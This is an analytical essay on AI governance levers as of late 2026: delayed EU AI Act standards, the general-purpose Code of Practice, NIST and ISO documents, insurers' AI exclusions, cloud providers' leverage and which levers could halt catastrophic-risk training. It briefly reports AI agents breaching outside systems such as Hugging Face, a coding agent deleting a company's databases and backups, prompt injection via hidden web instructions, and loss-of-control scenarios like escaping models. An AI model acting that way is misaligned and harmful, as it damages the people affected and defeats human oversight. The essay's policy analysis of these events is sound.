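Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards. Their members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN. The two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

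Experts appointed by the national bodies write each draft in a working group. During the public enquiry that follows, the national bodies vote on the draft and outsiders can comment through them. After dealing with the comments, the national bodies normally hold a formal vote before publication. The European Commission then decides whether to cite the standard. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers but do not draft.

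CEN and CENELEC were originally due to finish the standards by April 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and then a new one in August, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), the European Trade Union Confederation had expected drafts to enter public consultation one after another that summer. The first draft, on quality management, entered consultation only late in the year, and the consultation ran until 29 December, according to ICTRecht's *AI standards crucial for AI Act compliance*.

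In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed up the standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

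The standards remained behind schedule despite the measures. Work on the risk management standard had begun in April 2024, but Germany's public enquiry on it did not close until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, reached enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months late.

CEN and CENELEC published the quality management standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. The Commission cited it in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the Commission's request, whereas the Act itself took 39 months from proposal to publication.

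EN 18286 appears to be the only standard cited for the Act by early December 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires companies selling high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a document on the skills of AI ethicists.

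EN 18286 gives a company selling hiring software a clearer way to organise its testing, documentation and handling of complaints, but it does not specify how accurate the software must be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect in saying that it "changes everything".

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Companies had good reason to want the standards before the duties began. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) called the standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". They interviewed 23 European organisations,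 including the AI developer Mistral, about the drafts.

Most sellers of high-risk systems can check their own compliance, but a company selling biometric systems such as facial recognition may do so only if it applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, an outside body must approve the system, and several countries were late in designating such bodies.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until standards or other support became available, with final dates in case they never did. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, they agreed on 7 May 2026 to move the duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

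Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendment's introduction attributes the delay to late standards and national governments' slow progress in setting up authorities. Mondaq calls the rationale "operational rather than political". That is only partly convincing, because in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission could also have bypassed JTC 21, since the Act lets it write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so. Writing them would also have taken time and expertise, but the Commission could have started when the first deadline passed.

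The lack of standards was therefore a real difficulty for companies and a convenient argument for those who wanted a delay anyway. Parliament and the Council have at least ensured that if JTC 21 is late again, the duties will not be delayed without another amendment.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

This timetable affects frontier developers less because the Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, under a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. A frontier developer has to follow the high-risk rules only if it also sells a high-risk system, such as one for hiring. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

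Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Independent experts chosen by the Commission started work on it in September 2024 and published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, but the experts did not need their consensus. Signing is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity, but the Commission accepts the Code as a way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

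The safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. A signatory must assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. Under the chapter's most demanding term, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Unlike most of the American measures, this term applies to training as well as release.

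Under the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice, each developer decides what risk is acceptable, within a framework it writes itself. Some of the Code's terms are also vague enough that the European Commission has published guidance on how to read them. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment to make particular people responsible for risk. A signatory must assign four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it was done properly. The report adds a checklist because this part of the commitment most needed clarification. It appeared in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code.

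Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined any by early December. Signing the Code did not prevent OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from later breaking into outside systems. The Code may have improved what the companies told the AI Office, but most of that reporting is confidential.

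### NIST, ISO and standards for agents

The Code and the harmonised standards depend on the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, so they are poor evidence of what standards can do without new legislation. The documents from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are better evidence, and they require much less.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 at Congress's request. The framework divides a company's work on AI risk into four functions: setting policies and responsibilities, identifying the risks of a particular use, measuring those risks, and dealing with them. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions for each. NIST does not check whether anyone follows either document, and officials can easily rewrite them. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST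 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. It requires a company to set AI policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its processes, and an outside auditor can certify that the company complies. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard does not prohibit any model or set a level of risk at which training must stop, so a company can be certified and still train a very dangerous model.

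JTC 21 adopts existing international standards where it can, and adopting ISO/IEC 42001 might have saved it a lot of time. But the Commission judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its approach to risk is largely about helping an organisation meet its own objectives, while the Act's is about protecting people's health, safety and rights. The British standards body, BSI (2026), also pointed out in a webinar that the ISO standard lacks some things Article 17 requires, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance.

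In January 2026, CAISI, the office at NIST that tests frontier models, asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents against threats such as hidden instructions on a web page that trick an agent into misusing its access. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards and research on agents' security and identity. The work proved timely when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but CAISI does not appear to have issued a finished standard for containing agents by early December.

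| Document | Drafting time | What it requires of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | 38 months from request to publication (May 2023 to July 2026) | Nothing for a general-purpose model; a quality management system if it sells a high-risk system |
| Code of Practice | 9 months (September 2024 to July 2025) | If it signs: risk assessments, a safety framework and incident reports |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 18 months (July 2021 to January 2023) | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to it |
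| ISO/IEC 42001 | About three years (to December 2023) | Nothing, unless it wants a certificate or a customer demands one |
| CAISI's work on agents | Under way since January 2026 | Nothing yet |

### Why standards take so long

Consensus takes time, especially when the participants want different things. In June 2025 JTC 21 held internal ballots on two drafts, and both received many comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The experts then had to discuss them in a series of meetings. About 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that November, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, most of whom have other jobs, so progress depends on how much time their employers allow.

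A deeper problem is that AI systems are hard to measure in the way the Commission's checklist requires, with tests that are reproducible and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Nobody can test a hiring system on every kind of applicant it will assess. People can also disagree about what counts as a good result. A system's scores may predict job performance equally well for men and women, yet the system may wrongly reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Researchers proved in 2016 that, except in special cases, no scoring system can both predict equally well for two groups and have equal error rates for them when the proportion of qualified people differs between the groups. A committee that chooses one measure of fairness is therefore making a political decision as well as a technical one.

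JTC 21 has left some of these decisions to companies. Its draft on risk management requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* says the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Management procedures are easier to agree on than performance limits, which may be why the quality management standard came first.

### Who writes the standards

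Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, and 9% represented civil society. The Commission instead cites a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched two months later, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts.

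Membership may have changed between the two counts, but the difference probably owes more to how each count categorized members. A self-employed consultant with corporate clients could count as a consultant in the first count and an independent expert in the second. Outsiders cannot check, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, and even their internal list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

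Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, that it does not hold the affiliations, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm their commercial interests. It also argued that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies' employees, whose expertise the committee needs.

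The point about conflicts of interest is fair, but it does not explain why the public should not know who employs the experts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether that interest extends to minutes and participant lists (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

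Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards, and the trade unions' confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, so industry does not control all of the work. But limited funding restricts what such groups can do. The EU gives the confederation about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI. A large technology company could easily spend more than that on a few full-time specialists.

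### The case for waiting

Defenders of a slow process can argue that a premature standard would entrench poor tests. Companies would design products to pass them, auditors would build businesses around them, and a court might accept a pass as reasonable care. The 2022 American chip rule shows how a poorly chosen measure can fail, since Nvidia easily designed around its limit on interconnect speed. BIS replaced that limit after about a year, but JTC 21 might need several years to replace a bad test.

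This argument is strongest for tests of what a model can do. Researchers still disagree on how to measure whether a frontier model would resist human control, and a developer could train a model to do well on any test a standard prescribed. The Code of Practice avoids the problem by requiring evaluations without prescribing particular ones, though this gives developers a lot of discretion.

Scientific uncertainty is a much weaker reason for delay when a standard covers basic procedures. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* deals with logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. Companies have kept software logs for decades, yet the draft reached public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after it was due. A standard for test agents could start with network isolation, activity logs and someone with the authority to stop a test, without first settling how to measure a model's intentions.

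## Insurers and cloud companies

Developers would have a stronger reason to follow a standard for isolating test agents if insurers refused to cover those that ignored it and cloud companies stopped renting them computing power. In practice, insurers have mostly responded to AI by trying to withdraw cover from the businesses that use it, and no cloud company appears to have cut off a frontier developer over safety.

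### How insurers can make their customers safer

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, insist on precautions, send inspectors, or exclude a type of loss from the policy. Insurers have the most power over customers that cannot operate uninsured. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of oil shipping. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

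Steam boilers, which often exploded in nineteenth-century America, are a good example of insurers improving safety. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together. Its engineers examined customers' boilers regularly, and an owner who refused to make repairs could lose cover. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code, which states and cities gradually made law.

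The arrangement worked partly because an engineer could see corrosion or test a safety valve. Explosions were common enough for the company to learn their causes, and each one usually damaged a single site rather than producing thousands of claims at once. Boiler designs also changed slowly. Even so, almost fifty years passed between the company's founding and the code.

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

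In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose its cover because a plaintiff claimed that AI was involved. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

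Verisk, a company whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, issued three exclusions for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each removes:

| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
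| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a company's products and completed work |

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. It is less clear how many customers have lost cover. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have adopted Verisk's wording or something broader. But Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were using them. Lam's caution seems right, because approval only allows an insurer to add an exclusion, and a customer loses cover only when its own policy changes.

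CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, which seems premature while uptake is unknown. An exclusion is also a crude form of regulation, since a hospital that tests its AI carefully loses the same cover as one that does not.

### Why insurers withdraw instead of supervising

Insurance depends on customers having their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, costing $100 million. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims, so a year with more than 130 would be very rare.

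Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and that the only risk is a 1% chance each year of a defect that harms them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but it comes as a single loss of $10 billion. An insurer that charged only the average cost would need a hundred years of premiums to pay for it. Real losses would fall between these extremes. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*.

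Insurers also have little claims data to set prices with. CSIS points out that false output from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, a deepfake fraud cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. An insurer could price these different kinds of loss separately, but it would have few examples of each.

Insurers also can't easily see what their customers are doing. A company might buy cover because it knows its AI system is unreliable, or become careless once it has a policy. A boiler inspector could check for neglect, but most insurers have nobody who could examine a language model. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in London, participants said that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI. Restricted releases make models harder to assess. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges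 insurance for insurers, concluded in June 2026 that the market could not properly evaluate models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should promote good practice instead of excluding AI. But an exclusion takes a page of text, while supervision would require engineers who could keep up with new models. An insurer that demanded expensive tests might also lose customers to one that did not. According to CSIS's summary, a 2025 study by the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found similar problems in insurance against hacking, where insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing the ransoms.

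### Cover for OpenAI and Anthropic

By October 2025 OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is at most a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement, which Anthropic is paying from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive helps a company set money aside for claims, but it does not by itself bring in an outsider who could insist on safer practices.

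Anthropic warned in its IPO filing, made public on 26 October 2026, that a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also described insurance for AI-specific risks as a young market and said that Anthropic might not get cover for some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

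Investors still bought Anthropic's shares a month later. The company already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing. With that much money, it can train models without insurance, and no American law appears to require frontier developers to carry any for AI risks. If an insurer refuses to cover Anthropic, the company is therefore more exposed to lawsuits but can still train its next model.

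Business customers are in a weaker position. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, though it separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. A customer whose own insurer excludes AI could have to bear most of a large loss. CSIS reports that even large companies accept the terms because only a handful of developers sell frontier models. This limits customers' ability to get safer models or better terms by refusing to buy.

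### Specialist policies and AIUC-1

A few insurers examine AI systems before covering them. Under Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018, the insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular system, and the insurer pays if the system does worse. AXA XL offers AI cover to companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not to those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. This limit makes sense because a company can show an insurer how it runs its own model but knows much less about somebody else's.

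The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, is the company most like the boiler insurers. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Outside auditors check a company's controls, and testers try to make its agent misbehave. AIUC pairs this certification with insurance, which gives it a financial reason not to approve unsafe products. But its policies cover at most $50 million, far too little to influence a frontier developer with more than $100 billion in the bank. The standard is designed mainly for agents that businesses buy, so a developer could ignore it and still train a dangerous model.

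### Insurance after the agent breaches

Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. OpenAI revealed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach only on 21 July, so that disclosure cannot have prompted the work, but the breaches added urgency. In August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that MSIG, QBE, Beazley and other insurers were reviewing the wording of policies against hacking.

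Insurers usually write these policies for cases where an intruder enters a system without permission, but an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner gave it. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent with valid credentials took nine seconds to delete the databases and backups of a company called PocketOS. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers have started to state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI. But a company with $5 million of insurance might get only $500,000 for an AI claim.

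Victims of AI attacks may be better insured than the developers whose agents carry them out. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis from 3 December, notes that few cyber policies yet exclude AI attacks of the kind Hugging Face suffered. A company whose agent attacks somebody else is less likely to have cover, and may have to pay any damages itself. This liability under tort law gives developers some reason to isolate their tests, but insurance would weaken that incentive unless the insurer also required precautions.

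Such demands are beginning to appear. Beazley asks customers about their AI governance as a condition of cover, and Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops that system from exceeding its permitted access. These are sensible questions for a bank that uses agents, but no insurer appears to have made OpenAI or Anthropic change how it tests frontier models.

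### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s American insurers would not accept unlimited liability for a nuclear accident, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today each nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses.

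The scheme made nuclear power insurable because operators could not opt out and the government limited each operator's liability. Sharing the cost of accidents also gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects every plant, so insurers do not supervise the industry alone. The drawback of the liability limit is that operators would not have to pay for damage above it in a very large accident, though no American accident has come close to reaching it.

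The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. CSIS objects that reactors are few and easy to locate, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. This is a good reason to doubt that officials could easily add up the losses, but a weaker objection to making developers buy insurance, because there are fewer frontier developers than reactors.

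Either way, Congress would have to legislate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. This would also require Congress to legislate. Existing law allows insurers to demand safety measures, but it does not make frontier developers buy insurance.

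### What cloud companies can see and stop

A cloud company has more immediate power over a developer than an insurer does. It knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Training a frontier model takes thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, which would be hard to hide from the company that runs them. The cloud company usually cannot see what its customer is computing, and many customers would leave if it could. But it could write safety conditions into its contracts and, within hours, suspend a customer that broke them.

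#### The customer identification rule

The Commerce Department tried to make cloud companies use some of this knowledge. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, President Trump told it to propose within 180 days a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department did not propose the rule until January 2024. It would have made cloud companies collect foreign customers' names, addresses and payment details. Following President Biden's order on AI, the proposal would also have made them report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

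The 2024 proposal's reporting duty lost its main basis when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power requires some similar checks, but mainly through the companies that export chips. The 2024 proposal relied on existing emergency powers, so Congress did not cause the delay. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to American developers.

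#### Cut-offs in practice

Cloud companies have cut off other customers quickly. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before taking it offline over posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. Parler returned about a month later with another host.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit. Seven weeks earlier, The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere.

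Frontier developers would find it much harder to switch, because few suppliers have enough chips. PitchBook (2026) estimated that leaving SpaceX's data centres in an emergency would cost Anthropic between $3 billion and $5 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that SpaceX can end the contract on 90 days' notice. A cut-off could therefore delay a frontier developer's work considerably, but the supplier would need a reason to give up the income.

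### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Amazon came closest to using its position against a frontier developer in June 2026, when it took its concerns about Claude Fable 5 to the government. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who warned senior officials about security risks in Anthropic's models (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). Politico reported that Amazon raised the problem on 11 June. The Commerce Department issued its export order the next day.

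It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. The Financial Express article *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not discuss the details.

Amazon's warning to officials is more credible because Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and earns a lot of money from it, so it had something to lose. But Amazon also sells competing AI models, and Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Outsiders cannot judge whether Amazon was being responsible, trying to hurt a competitor's product, or answering a question from the government. An independent laboratory reporting the same weakness would have attracted much less suspicion.

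### Investors, suppliers and competitors

Anthropic's other large suppliers have similar conflicts. The table draws on figures from Anthropic's share-offering document, as well as Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

| Cloud company | Investment | Supply | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
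| Amazon | Shares in Anthropic | At least $110 billion from Anthropic by 2036 | Nova models |
| Google | Shares in Anthropic | $111 billion from Anthropic | Gemini models |
| Microsoft | 27% of OpenAI's for-profit arm in October 2025 | Much of OpenAI's computing power; $31 billion from Anthropic | Has listed OpenAI as a competitor since 2024 |
| SpaceX | No known stake in Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic into 2029 | Grok models |

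A cloud company that cut off a major developer would lose revenue and could reduce the value of its shares in that developer. This gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft a strong reason to overlook all but the most serious safety problems. A developer also has little reason to tell a cloud company about a dangerous weakness if that company might use the information to improve its own models.

Cloud companies could also use safety as a pretext for disadvantaging competitors. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might favour their own models in price, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If several suppliers agreed to refuse the same developer, they might break antitrust law.

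Contracts could reduce these problems by letting an independent evaluator decide when a cloud company must suspend a training run. Such contracts would still not cover developers that train mainly in their own data centres, such as Google and xAI.

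## Which levers reach catastrophic risk

Most of the levers deal with harms that people have already suffered, such as a teenager's death or a leaked conversation. The dangers that most worry AI safety researchers are much larger and, so far, hypothetical. A contract that let an independent evaluator suspend a training run would be one of the few levers that could prevent such a disaster.

### What developers and governments mean by catastrophe

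Catastrophic risk usually covers two dangers. In mass-casualty misuse, someone uses a model to do great damage, for example by making a biological weapon. In a loss of control, people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes the EU's Code of Practice, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". American lawmakers use similar language. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites "loss of human control" in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, and a 2025 federal bill that would test models for "scheming behavior".

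Thresholds for catastrophic risk vary a lot. California's SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

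Deepfakes, defamation, biased decisions and misinformation dominated the 1,213 cases that Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. He had language models from two rival developers classify each case independently, and settled their disagreements under rules set beforehand. Only 81 cases, under 7%, combined physical harm with a system that acted largely on its own, a category that includes driverless cars. The database relies on public reports, so it probably misses failures inside companies. But judges and regulators mostly see the same public cases, so they have had little practice with anything resembling a catastrophe.

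### Four requirements

A lever has to work before the harm occurs, because compensation is of little use after a catastrophe. Perez finds that courts and agencies mostly issue stop orders after an incident, and that they are worst equipped for a disaster that unfolds faster than they can act. Aviation regulators are among the quickest. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash, before anyone had established the cause, but the two crashes had already killed 346 people. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) contrasts emergency powers, which officials use once a crisis has arrived, with approval rules like those for medicines. Under such rules, an AI developer would have to make a case for a model's safety before starting to develop it.

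A rule meant to reduce catastrophic risk also has to cover models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper explain that employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model edit the company's code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers never see these systems, so they cannot report problems with them. A rule that applied only from a model's release would miss a model that escaped during testing or one that was helping to build a more dangerous successor.

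Someone must then judge the technical evidence, since an unnecessary halt could be very costly. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. AI companies could make the same objection to an order that treated all frontier models alike.

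Finally, somebody must be able to compel a halt, and the halt has to work. Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies he surveyed. An order may also fail for technical reasons, because an agent can run on several companies' servers at once and a copy of a model can survive after its developer deletes the original. Most of Perez's cases where a stop was possible but missing lacked legal authority, though those involving autonomous systems and physical harms usually lacked the technical means. The overall result depends partly on his decision to count most deepfakes as a legal problem, but the finding on autonomous systems suggests that the power to order a halt would not be enough.

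### How the levers compare

The table applies these requirements to the levers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Lever | Acts before harm | Covers internal models | Judges technical evidence | Compels a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes: orders can take effect at once | Partly: only foreign employees' access | Partly: CAISI can test models, but there is no published standard | Partly: access and exports, not training at home |
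| Federal purchasing | Yes: conditions come before the sale | Barely: only models the government buys | Partly: agencies can test what they buy | No: a developer can give up the sale |
| White House Accord and SI Force | Yes: the pledges cover training | Yes, on paper | Weakly: companies choose their own auditors | No: neither has legal force |
| FTC | Partly: it must show deception or likely injury | Partly: it can demand internal records | Partly: it can question executives under oath | Partly: only for unlawful practices, usually by settlement |
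| European data protection authorities | Yes: they can issue emergency orders | Partly: training on personal data | No: their expertise is in privacy | Partly: only the use of personal data |
| Private lawsuits | Rarely: most plaintiffs need an injury | Partly: plaintiffs can obtain internal documents | Partly: each side brings its own experts | Rarely: judges prefer narrow orders |
| State attorneys general | Partly: they need no injury of their own | Partly: they can subpoena internal records | Weakly: few offices have AI specialists | Untested: some want limits on self-improving models |
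| Technical standards | Yes: developers can apply them during design | Possibly: it depends on the text | Partly: no accepted test of human control exists | No: they need a law or contract behind them |
| Insurers | Yes: they can set conditions for cover | Possibly: if the policy covers testing | Weakly: few employ suitable engineers | No: rich developers can go uninsured |
| Cloud companies | Yes: they can suspend an account within hours | Yes, on rented chips | Weakly: they rarely see what a customer computes | Partly: not in a developer's own data centres |

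No lever meets all four requirements. Officials could combine some levers, for example by having CAISI test a model and the Commerce Department act on the result. But no existing power clearly lets them order an American company to stop training a model in the United States.

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make developers report on training, comes closest to reaching catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could in theory use the act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, or to order other companies to put different work ahead of potentially dangerous models. The institute considers either use unlikely and more aggressive than any past use, because no administration has allocated resources under the act since the Cold War.

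Lawyers disagree about even milder uses. A May 2026 Lawfare article on whether the president could require vetting of models treated the Defense Production Act as a possible basis but rejected the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act. A 2025 paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that parts of Biden's order went beyond what the Defense Production Act allows. The act is also temporary. Its latest extension ran only through September, according to a February 2026 Lawfare article, so using it now would depend on a further renewal.

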